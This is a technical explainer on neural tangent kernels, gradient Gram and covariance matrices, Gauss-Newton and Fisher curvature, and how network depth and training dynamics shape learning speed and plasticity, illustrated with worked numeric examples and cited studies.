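The differences in speed can be large. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits and a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At their learning rate of 1, the formula gives about 15 steps to halve the error along the first eigenvector and about 640 to halve it along the second. The first eigenvector is almost constant across the images, so the network quickly learns to raise or lower every output together and learns the differences between digits more slowly. The gap between the first two eigenvalues also depends on the network's design. It became about ten times larger when Jacot and colleagues gave ten times as much influence to the bias parameters, which add a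 constant to each unit's input.

### Infinitely wide networks

This analysis assumes that K stays fixed. It does in a linear model, but in a neural network the output gradients depend on the parameters, so every training step changes K. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change disappears in one limiting case.

Jacot and colleagues' theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The parameters start as independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units below it. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a value that depends on the inputs, the depth of the network, the type of unit and the scale of the random parameters, but not on the random draw. The kernel then keeps this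 value during training of any fixed length, provided that the size of the errors, summed over time, stays bounded. For the squared loss it does, because the errors only shrink. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps and smooth units, although Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold without the smoothness and used ReLU units in their experiments.

A network with one hidden layer shows why width has this effect. The scaling multiplies each hidden unit's contribution to the output by 1/√width. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is therefore of order 1/√width, and gradient descent moves each weight by about that much. The kernel is an average over all the hidden units, each of which has hardly changed, so the kernel hardly changes either. The output can still change a great deal because the small changes in all the units' contributions add up. The kernel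 of a network 100 times as wide should move about a tenth as much.

Jacot and colleagues checked this by training four-layer networks for 200 steps from ten random starting points. The kernel visibly grew during training with 500 units per layer, but stayed almost the same with 10,000. In another test, they set a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector for MNIST. Wider networks' outputs followed the predicted straight path to the target more closely, but narrower networks arrived sooner. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this was because the narrower networks' kernels grew, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

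Training is called lazy training when the kernel stays nearly fixed, and rich training or feature learning when the kernel adapts to the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that an infinitely wide network can train in either regime, depending on how the initial scale of the parameters and the learning rate change with the width.

### Proofs that training succeeds

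If K is fixed and its smallest eigenvalue is positive, every part of the error shrinks to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when all the eigenvalues are positive, any pattern of errors on the training set can be corrected by changing the parameters. A neural network's loss can have saddle points and poor local minima, but gradient descent can't get stuck at one while the smallest eigenvalue is positive, because any remaining error then gives a nonzero gradient.

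Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this into a proof for finite networks. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the squared loss and, in the main version, training of the first layer only. Each entry of the kernel is then

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (fraction of hidden units active on both inputs),

where xᵢ is the input of example i. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width version of this matrix. Du and colleagues first proved that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The rest of the proof concerns whether the kernel stays close enough to its starting value.

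For infinitely small steps, the squared length of the error changes at the rate −2qᵀKq. While the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ₀/2, this rate is at most −λ₀|q|², and so

|q(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) |q(0)|².

Because the errors shrink exponentially, the gradients do too, which limits the total distance each hidden unit's weights travel to an amount proportional to 1/√width. If the network is wide enough, the weights move so little that few hidden units switch on or off for any input. The kernel therefore stays near its starting value, which keeps its smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2. Fast learning keeps the kernel stable, and a stable kernel keeps learning fast. This argument isn't circular, because the smallest eigenvalue would have to fall to λ₀/2 at some first moment, and the bound on the weights holds up to that moment and rules this out.

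The required width is enormous. It grows in proportion to n⁶/λ₀⁴, where n is the number of examples, and for 1,000 examples n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The guaranteed speed can also be very low, since the bound uses only the smallest eigenvalue, whatever the labels are. Arora and colleagues improved on this second point by tracking every eigenvector. For a sufficiently wide network with small initial parameters, they proved that the length of the error after t steps is

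√[(1 − ηλ₁)²ᵗ(v₁ · y)² + … + (1 − ηλₙ)²ᵗ(vₙ · y)²]

up to an arbitrarily small amount, where y is the vector of labels. This is the formula behind their result on random labels, but it requires a width that grows even faster, in proportion to n⁷. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the approach to deep networks by working out, layer by layer, how wide they must be for the random kernel to lie close to its infinite-width value.

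Classifiers and language models usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. With this loss, the formula −ηKq still gives the change in the outputs, but q is no longer proportional to the distance from a target, so the error doesn't split into independent parts. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) also proved, in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, that the kernel can't stay fixed indefinitely in two-class problems. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so it never reaches its minimum. If the smallest eigenvalue stayed above some positive number, training would push the outputs, and with them the parameters, towards infinity, and the kernel would leave its starting value. This happens at any finite width, but only when training goes on without limit. For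 a fixed training time, a wide enough network may still stay close to the theory.

### When the kernel moves

In the finite networks people use, the empirical NTK describes the next step accurately if the step is small. Predicting the whole run would require knowing how K will change, and K changes most when the network is learning most.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changed in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated each kernel as one long list of numbers and defined the kernel distance as one minus the cosine between two such lists. The kernel velocity is the rate at which this distance grows. It was high at first, dropped within two or three epochs (passes through the training data) and then settled at a low value that was still above zero late in a run of 200 epochs. The same pattern appeared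 when the learning rate was constant, so the drop does not depend on lowering the learning rate during training.

To test whether the kernel's changes during training were useful, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which has a fixed kernel, and continued training. Switching after three or four epochs gave a final error at most a third of that from switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as training normally for all 200. Much of the kernel's improvement therefore happens within a few epochs, but the kernel keeps improving for much longer.

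The theorem by Jacot and colleagues requires both a very wide network and small steps, so large steps could explain why the initial kernel did so badly. Fort and colleagues therefore compared the linear model with a normal network trained at a very low learning rate. The normal network still did better during the first few epochs, so small steps alone don't make a network of ordinary width behave as if its kernel were fixed.

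Fort and colleagues regarded training as approximately linear after the first few epochs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, using the same measure of distance. In their image networks, the kernel changed a great deal up to about step 2,000. After that, its distance from any chosen reference point rose and then levelled off, which suggests that the kernel was still changing, but only within a narrow region. These changes still mattered, because the later they switched to a linear model, the better the test accuracy generally was, especially after step 2,000. Zhou and colleagues also report a network whose kernel kept changing without any clear division into phases.

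### Movement towards the task

The kernel distance measures how far K moves but not whether the movement speeds up learning. Suppose the targets in the two-example case are 1 and −1 and the network starts by predicting zero for both. With an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, the error lies entirely in the slow direction. If the entry changed to −0.9, the eigenvalues would still be 1.9 and 0.1, so the condition number would stay the same, but the error would lie entirely in the fast direction and a single step would remove 95 percent of it.

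A measure called kernel-target alignment captures this. It is

yᵀKy / (|y|² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In the example, the change from 0.9 to −0.9 raises the alignment from 0.05 to nearly 1.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the alignment while training networks on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes with the squared loss. The largest eigenvalue of K rose to the limit set by the learning rate and then fluctuated around it, much as the sharpness does. Meanwhile, the leading eigenvectors turned towards the targets. When they trained the same network to about the same loss at different learning rates, higher rates gave greater alignment. Most of the increase came while the sharpness was falling. In a fully connected network, the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step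 in such periods, but changed by only 0.0003 and −0.0014 per step in the two periods when the sharpness was rising. They found a similar pattern in a vision transformer and derived the effect mathematically for a two-layer linear network. A high learning rate can therefore speed up training both by taking longer steps and by turning the kernel's fast directions towards the targets.

Alignment between the kernel and the labels doesn't always rise steadily. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. In its experiments, the network's internal representations were changing well before the late improvement began, contrary to a theory that the kernel stays fixed until then. Alignment rose throughout some runs but went up and down in others. By contrast, *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*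 (2025), which studies networks that fit the distribution of particles inside the proton, describes an early phase in which the kernel aligns with the target, followed by a lazy phase.

Some recent measurements suggest that the kernel eventually almost stops changing. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked it through 800 epochs of training a vision transformer and found that most of the change happened in the first 50. Heat maps of the kernel looked virtually identical from epoch 219 onwards. But these kernels covered only ten training points, and a heat map may not show the small, continuing changes that Zhou and colleagues found useful.

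The fixed-kernel approximation works better when a pretrained language model is fine-tuned on a narrower task. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), which compares kernels by the same cosine that Fort and colleagues used, reports that the cosine with the initial kernel stayed close to 1 during fine-tuning, although the kernel wasn't strictly constant. The cosine ignores overall size, so the kernel could still have grown or shrunk, which would speed up or slow down learning equally in every direction. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) measured kernels at five token positions in four layers of LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The kernels changed early in fine-tuning, by an amount that depended on the task, but between the first and fourth epochs their similarity to the starting kernels changed by only 0.0015 on average. The paper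 still treats the fixed kernel as a useful approximation for making predictions, not as an exact description of fine-tuning.

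## How are the two matrices related to each other and to curvature?

For a network with one output, the gradient Gram matrix G equals the neural tangent kernel K with an extra factor for each example's error. The loss gradient of example i is gᵢ = qᵢJᵢ, so the dot product of two loss gradients is

gᵢ · gⱼ = qᵢ(Jᵢ · Jⱼ)qⱼ = qᵢKᵢⱼqⱼ.

Let D be the diagonal matrix with the loss derivatives q₁, …, qₖ on its diagonal. For all pairs of examples together, the formula becomes

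G = DKD.

The entries of G therefore add up to qᵀKq, the quantity that sets how fast a small step lowers the total loss.

### Collinearity from the network, signs from the labels

Dividing each entry of G by the lengths of the two gradients gives C. Since the length of gᵢ is |qᵢ||Jᵢ|, the sizes of the errors cancel and only their signs remain:

Cᵢⱼ = sign(qᵢ) × K̂ᵢⱼ × sign(qⱼ), where K̂ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / (|Jᵢ||Jⱼ|).

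K̂ is the cosine-scaled kernel, the table of cosines between output gradients. If S is the diagonal matrix of the signs, then C = SK̂S. When no error is zero, S only reverses the signs of some rows and columns. As when (5, 1) replaced (−5, 1) in the three-gradient example, this leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so C and K̂ have the same ones. How closely the loss gradients lie along one line depends on the network and its inputs. Which way each gradient points along that line depends on whether the prediction is too high or too low, and so on the label. (An example with zero error has no loss gradient, so its cosines are undefined.)

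How to read a published heat map depends on which matrix it shows. Lyle and colleagues used C in their 2023 paper on plasticity, but their 2024 paper shows K and K̂ for samples of 64 inputs. A heat map of K̂ can be bright and positive everywhere even when half the squares in the heat map of C are negative.

The two-example kernel with 0.9 off the diagonal, whose eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, shows how much the errors matter.

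| Errors | Off-diagonal entry of G | Off-diagonal entry of C | qᵀKq | qᵀKq / \|q\|² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1, −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3, −1 | −2.7 | −0.9 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

With errors of 1 and 1, a small step lowers the loss 19 times as fast as with errors of 1 and −1. Errors of 3 and −1 give the same C as errors of 1 and −1, but the loss falls almost five times as fast per unit of squared error because the larger gradient outweighs the smaller one.

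C has the eigenvalues of K̂, not those of K. If two output gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 10, K has eigenvalues 1 and 100, so one error shrinks much more slowly than the other. But C is the identity matrix, with both eigenvalues equal to 1. The condition number of C therefore doesn't reflect slow learning caused by output gradients of unequal length.

### Why random targets expose a collinear kernel

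Suppose that 512 examples have output gradients of length 1, that every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.9, and that every error is 1 or −1. If all the errors have the same sign, every off-diagonal entry of C is 0.9 and qᵀKq is about 236,000. If the signs are random, about half the off-diagonal entries become −0.9 because the two examples have errors of opposite sign. Sorting the examples by the sign of their error would show the two opposed groups as blocks. The positive and negative off-diagonal entries cancel on average, so the expected value of qᵀKq is only 512.

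The value of 512 alone doesn't show that learning will be slow, because output gradients at right angles to one another would also give 512. The two kernels differ in their eigenvalues. The collinear kernel has one eigenvalue of about 461, for the part of the error that all the examples share, and 511 eigenvalues of 0.1, for the rest. About 90 percent of the expected progress comes from the shared part, which exists only because random signs rarely balance exactly. With a learning rate of 1/461, one step removes the shared part, but the rest of the error then takes about 3,200 steps to halve. If the output gradients were at right angles, a learning rate of 1 would remove the whole error in one step.

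The probe task for measuring plasticity has this effect by design, because its targets contain a nearly random sine. If the network's predictions are all close to their mean, each error has the opposite sign to the sine, so the signs of the errors are almost random. Adding the same constant to every target instead of the sine would make the test much easier, since all the errors would have the same sign and training with a collinear kernel would remove them quickly.

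Changing the targets immediately changes q and G, but K stays the same until the parameters change. Lyle and colleagues (2024) use this to argue that a kernel well aligned with the errors on one task may be poorly aligned with the errors on the next.

### Networks with several outputs

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so qᵢ is a list of ten derivatives and Jᵢ is a matrix with ten rows. The loss gradient is gᵢ = Jᵢᵀqᵢ, which gives

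Gᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀKᵢⱼqⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = JᵢJⱼᵀ

is now a ten-by-ten block of the kernel. The entries of G still add up to qᵀKq, but C and the cosine-scaled kernel can no longer have the same eigenvalues. C has one eigenvalue per image, while the kernel has ten. Each entry of G combines 100 entries of the kernel, with weights that depend on the errors, so the errors affect the size of each cosine as well as its sign.

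For example, suppose two images have identical output gradients, and the gradients for different outputs have length one and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the images' loss gradients then equals the cosine between their error lists, which can take any value from −1 to 1.

With the cross-entropy loss, the error list is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the error lists of two images have a cosine of 1 when the images are of the same class and −1/9 when they are of different classes. With two classes, each given a probability of 0.5, the cosine for images of different classes would be −1. In this example, having more classes weakens the opposition between images of different classes, even though the images' output gradients are identical.

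### The kernel and the Gauss-Newton matrix

K also contains information about the curvature of the loss. Let wᵢ be the second derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output fᵢ, and let W be the diagonal matrix of these values. Differentiating the total loss twice gives the Hessian,

H = JᵀWJ + R, where R = q₁∇²f₁ + … + qₖ∇²fₖ,

and ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. JᵀWJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The residual term, R, comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters.

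For the squared loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², every wᵢ is 1 and the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K = JJᵀ, for the same reason that G/k and M share theirs. When R is negligible, the sharpness and the largest eigenvalue of K therefore set the same limit on the learning rate. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) uses the shared eigenvalues to study JᵀJ through the smaller matrix K.

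Other losses require weighting by a matrix W. Replacing J with W^½J in the argument shows that W^½KW^½ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JᵀWJ. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) calls W^½KW^½ the loss-weighted Gram matrix and uses the equality to connect the kernel with the loss of curvature in networks that stop learning.

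The equality holds only for the non-zero eigenvalues. With 512 examples, one output and a billion parameters, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 512 non-zero eigenvalues. Its condition number is therefore infinite, even when K is well conditioned and the network can fit every example quickly. The zero eigenvalues belong to directions in which a small step doesn't change any training output. *ViViT* (2021) uses this low-rank structure to compute all the eigenvalues exactly without building the large matrix.

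### When the residual term matters

R is zero if the outputs are linear functions of the parameters. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) notes that this happens in the limit where the neural tangent kernel stays fixed. R also shrinks as the errors shrink. For the squared loss, *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the Gauss-Newton matrix as essentially equal to the Hessian close to convergence.

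Early in training, the Hessian can come entirely from R. This happens in a network with two parameters, a and b, whose output is ab, trained on a single example with target 1. At a = b = 0 the output gradient is zero, so K, the loss gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix are all zero. But the Hessian, which here equals R, has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. The point is therefore a saddle, and gradient descent can reach the target after a small increase in both a and b.

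K alone can't reveal a saddle like this one, because the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues for the usual loss functions, which are convex in the outputs. Any negative curvature must therefore come from R. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone* reports that in trained networks the Gauss-Newton matrix usually accounts for the few very large eigenvalues of the Hessian, while R contributes many small ones. K is therefore a better guide to the sharpness than to curvature in the flatter directions.

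R also contains the derivatives of the output gradients, so it describes how K is about to change. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tested whether this information has practical effects by training image networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient, which puts the Hessian directly into the update. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU units and networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose with GELU but fell with ReLU.

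The ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, so software treats its second derivative as zero everywhere, and much of R disappears. When Dauphin and colleagues supplied an artificial second derivative for the ReLU, the ReLU network nearly matched the GELU network. Removing the second derivative from the GELU made it perform about as badly as the ReLU. These experiments measured accuracy on new images rather than training speed, but they show that ignoring R can lead to wrong predictions about a training method.

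R seems to matter less for how fast language models train. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 150 million parameters using the Gauss-Newton method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Gauss-Newton matrix. This evens out the learning speeds of the fast and slow directions. For a linear model with the squared loss and an invertible K, one step removes all the error, however large the condition number.

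In Abreu and colleagues' version, each step replaces the network with its linear approximation, which has a fixed kernel, and then trains that approximation. With very large batches, the method reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer. Each step takes a lot of computation, so the method isn't a practical replacement. The result shows that large gains are possible without R, but using R might increase them further, since Abreu and colleagues didn't compare the method with one that uses R.

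### The Fisher matrix and the "empirical Fisher"

Gradients can give the Gauss-Newton matrix exactly if the labels are drawn at random from the network's own predictions. For a network that predicts probabilities, the Fisher matrix, F, is the average of ggᵀ over such labels, summed over the training inputs, where g is the loss gradient for the drawn label. F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the cross-entropy loss and for the squared loss, which corresponds to a normal distribution with variance one around each prediction.

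The "empirical Fisher" uses the actual training labels instead:

g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₖgₖᵀ = kM.

This is the uncentred second-moment matrix without the division by k. *Position* (2025), a paper about software for curvature matrices, also calls it the "gradient covariance".

For a network with one output, the two matrices differ only in how they weight the examples:

F = JᵀWJ, but kM = JᵀD²J.

F weights each example by the curvature of its loss, while kM weights it by its squared error. If a two-class network with the cross-entropy loss gives the correct class a probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p) and the squared error is (1 − p)².

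| Probability of the correct class | Weight in F | Weight in kM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

An example that the network gets confidently wrong has a large gradient but very little curvature. Such examples are common just after the labels change, when the network is still confident in its old answers.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue against treating kM as a measure of curvature. With the squared loss, kM goes to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit, but the Hessian generally does not. They reply to the common defence that kM approaches F near a minimum by pointing out that this requires a model that can represent the true probabilities and enough data to find them. A simple model often cannot represent those probabilities, and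 a network large enough to do so can usually fit every training label, which makes the individual gradients vanish.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that, for classifiers trained on fixed labels, the usual argument for equality requires the network to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax output reaches only with infinitely large parameter values.

Thomas and colleagues give the counterexample of estimating the mean of some numbers by minimizing half the average squared distance to them. If the numbers are −10 and 10, the best estimate is 0, where the gradients are 10 and −10 and M is 100. If the numbers are −0.1 and 0.1, M is 0.01. The curvature is 1 in both cases. Here M measures how much the data vary around the estimate, and collecting more data would not bring it closer to the curvature.

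Far from a minimum, kM can also give the wrong direction. Kunstner and colleagues computed steps in linear models by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of either kM or F. On a data set of Boston house prices, the two steps sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. They suggest that methods based on kM work in practice because these methods take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) repeats this explanation.

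### How similar are they in practice?

M and the Hessian measure different things, but they are often aligned in trained networks. Thomas and colleagues found that the two were closely aligned but differed in scale. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes other measurements, in which the gradient's variance matched the curvature closely in an image network and reasonably well in a transformer.

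Doubling the loss doubles the Hessian H but quadruples Σ, so Σ can't be a fixed multiple of H. Zhang and colleagues still found that the two matrices nearly shared their eigenvectors in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. When they expressed Σ in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors, the average size of the correlation between different directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation.

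Within each fully connected layer, the gradient variance in each direction grew roughly as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for the squared loss and higher for cross-entropy. If it were 2, a direction with ten times the curvature would have a hundred times the variance. Gradient noise can therefore help locate high-curvature directions, but using it to estimate curvature may exaggerate the differences between directions.

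*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) uses the effective rank of kM to estimate how many directions of the loss landscape are curved at the start of each new task, because the Hessian was too large to compute. Its justification is that any direction with zero curvature is at right angles to every per-example gradient.

That is true of the Gauss-Newton matrix if the loss on every example has positive curvature, but R can make it false for the Hessian. In the network with output ab, if the target is 3 and a = b = 1, the gradient is (−2, −2) and the Hessian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The gradient therefore lies along the direction in which the Hessian has no curvature.

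The sizes of the errors also affect the effective rank of kM. Suppose the loss is the squared loss and 100 examples have output gradients of length one, all at right angles to one another. The Gauss-Newton matrix then has 100 equal non-zero eigenvalues, so its effective rank at the 99 percent level is 99. If one example has an error of 100 and the others have errors of 1, the largest eigenvalue of kM makes up more than 99 percent of the total, so the effective rank of kM is 1.

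Lewandowski and colleagues reduced these problems by measuring the rank at the start of a task, when errors are usually large throughout the data set, and by looking at its relative decline. Their measure still describes the spread of the loss gradients more directly than it describes curvature.

### Where the matrices diverge

G and K differ most near a perfect fit. With the squared loss, reducing every error by a factor of 1,000 makes the entries of G a million times smaller. K may hardly change, and the network may still be able to learn new targets quickly. G can therefore be near zero because training has succeeded, but K is near zero only if the outputs barely respond to the parameters.

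*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that, with cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also goes to zero as a classifier approaches a perfect fit, because both the Gauss-Newton matrix and R vanish. The unweighted kernel K can still be large at that point, so a flat loss landscape on the old task doesn't imply that the network will learn a new task slowly.

C is defined as long as no error is exactly zero, but near a perfect fit it can be misleading. If a prediction moves from 0.001 above its target to 0.001 below, every off-diagonal entry in that example's row and column of C changes sign. A heat map of C then looks very different, although K and the loss have hardly changed.

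Summing G over all of training avoids depending on a single moment. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses such a sum, called the loss path kernel, to measure how similar two examples are over the whole run.

K has the opposite weakness, since it can look healthy when the network can't correct its current errors. If K has 511 eigenvalues of 1 and one of zero, its effective rank is almost as high as possible, but the network makes no progress on a task whose errors lie entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs similar failures for measures used to assess plasticity, including measures of rank. In these cases, the measures have favourable values, but the network can't improve at all on some tasks, even with exact gradients.

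In the table, the formulas for G, C and M are for a network with one output.

| Matrix | Formula | One row per | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel, K | JJᵀ | example and output | How a step on one example changes the output on another | The labels and current errors |
| Gradient Gram matrix, G | DKD | example | How a step on one example changes the loss on another | Whether small entries come from small errors or from an unresponsive network |
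| Gradient covariance matrix, C | SK̂S | example | Which loss gradients agree and which oppose each other | The lengths of the gradients |
| Uncentred second moment, M | JᵀD²J / k | parameter | The directions in which loss gradients are large | Curvature, and whether gradients cancel |
| Parameter-space gradient covariance, Σ | M − ggᵀ | parameter | The noise in the training gradient | Curvature and the mean gradient |
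| Gauss-Newton matrix | JᵀWJ | parameter | The curvature of the loss if the outputs were linear in the parameters | Negative curvature and coming changes in K |
| Hessian, H | JᵀWJ + R | parameter | The full curvature of the loss | Whether the gradients of different examples agree |

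## Why do some networks learn slowly from the first step?

The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel set how fast each part of the error shrinks. Training on a fixed task can therefore be slow from the first step if the kernel is ill-conditioned at initialization, or if the targets lie mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Very deep networks can have ill-conditioned kernels, and fine detail in the targets tends to lie along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

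### How depth changes the kernel

Two different inputs produce different activations in a network's first layer, and each later layer can bring these activations closer together or push them further apart. If every layer brings them closer, all inputs end up with nearly the same activations and output gradients, so every entry of K approaches the same value. If every layer pushes them apart, the output gradients end up almost at right angles to each other, and K approaches a diagonal matrix.

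Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate both cases with a simpler kernel,

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / h),

where h controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose that two training inputs are a distance of 1 apart. If h is 1,024, the off-diagonal entry is 0.999 and the condition number is about 2,000, so the model learns the difference between the two targets very slowly. If h is 0.1, the off-diagonal entry is 0.00005 and the condition number is almost exactly 1, so the model fits both targets quickly. But its prediction for a new input at a distance of 1 from both is close to zero whatever the labels are, because almost nothing carries over from the training inputs.

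Xiao and colleagues studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks with smooth units such as tanh. How such a network learns depends on a number χ, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between the activations of two nearly identical inputs. The type of unit and the scale of the random weights and biases determine χ. A network is ordered if χ is below 1, chaotic if it is above 1, and critical if it is exactly 1.

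| | Ordered (χ < 1) | Critical (χ = 1) | Chaotic (χ > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K at great depth | All entries equal | Off-diagonal entries one third of the diagonal ones | Diagonal |
| Condition number with m examples and l layers | Grows roughly as 1/(lχˡ) | Approaches (m + 2)/2 | Approaches 1 |
| Influence of the labels on predictions for new inputs | Persists at any depth | Shrinks as 1/l | Shrinks exponentially |

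In the ordered phase, the network can raise or lower all its outputs together but can hardly change one relative to another. If χ is 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies the condition number by about 100. On the critical line, the condition number stops growing with depth but still depends on the number of examples, m. For 512 examples, it approaches 257. For ReLU networks with the usual initial weights, the limit is (m + 3)/3, which is about 172 for 512 examples.

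Xiao and colleagues tested the theory by training convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 400 combinations of weight scale and depth. Far into the chaotic phase, every network fitted the training images perfectly but classified only about 10 percent of new images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, accuracy on the training images fell as depth increased, but the networks generalized better. The depths at which each failure appeared matched the formulas.

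They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, keeps the condition number finite in the ordered phase if it is applied just before the output. Dropout there acts much like adding a constant to the diagonal of K, which raises the smallest eigenvalues.

Networks of ordinary width can differ greatly from these averages. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a result showing that the kernel becomes highly random when a network is deep relative to its width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis to Probe Convergence in Physics-informed Neural Solvers* (2025) cites a proof that this randomness grows exponentially with depth in chaotic and critical networks. Two networks with the same design may therefore have quite different kernels.

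### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found that nearby inputs can have unrelated gradients in deep ReLU networks. They built networks that take a single number as input, and computed the derivative of the output with respect to that number at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives resembled white noise, so the value at one point gave almost no information about the value at the next.

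The rate at which this happens follows from counting paths. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit is a sum over all the paths from that unit to the output, and a path counts only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active on any one input and a quarter are active on any two. Each layer then halves the share of active paths that two inputs have in common, so the correlation between their derivatives after L layers is

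1/2ᴸ,

which is below 0.001 after ten layers.

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. At each layer, the variance of the derivatives is multiplied by 1 + 1 = 2 and their covariance by 1 + ½ = 1.5, where the first term comes from the skip connection and the second from the layer itself. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 1.5/2 = ¾ at each layer and falls to about 0.06 after ten layers.

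Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 over the minibatch, slows the decay of the correlation in residual networks to about 1/√L. Multiplying each layer's own contribution by a small factor slows the decay further. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.1 without this factor and 0.7 with a factor of 0.1.

These results concern derivatives with respect to inputs and units, whereas K contains gradients with respect to parameters. The chain rule connects them. For a fully connected layer, let aᵢ be the list of activations that enter the layer on example i, and let δᵢ be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The layer's weights contribute

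(aᵢ · aⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ)

to Kᵢⱼ. Shattering makes δᵢ · δⱼ small for layers far from the output, so these layers add to the diagonal of K but hardly at all to the other entries. The last few layers are not affected. If each of 50 layers contributes 1 to the diagonal, the off-diagonal entries are on average at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so a typical cosine between output gradients is at most 0.04.

The assumption about active units holds on average when the network uses batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, the share of units active on both inputs rose with depth, so the inputs became more alike. Adding batch normalization to a plain deep network can therefore replace this problem with the opposite one.

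The same pattern appeared in randomly initialized networks applied to CIFAR-10 images. In networks with two layers, a sorted heat map of the gradients' covariance showed groups of similar images. With 50 layers, the groups had disappeared in the plain network but remained visible in the residual one. Relative to the spread of the gradients, the mean gradient of a minibatch also shrank faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones. The mean shrinks in this way as the gradients approach right angles to one another. If 256 gradients of equal length are all at right angles, their mean is one sixteenth as long as each of them.

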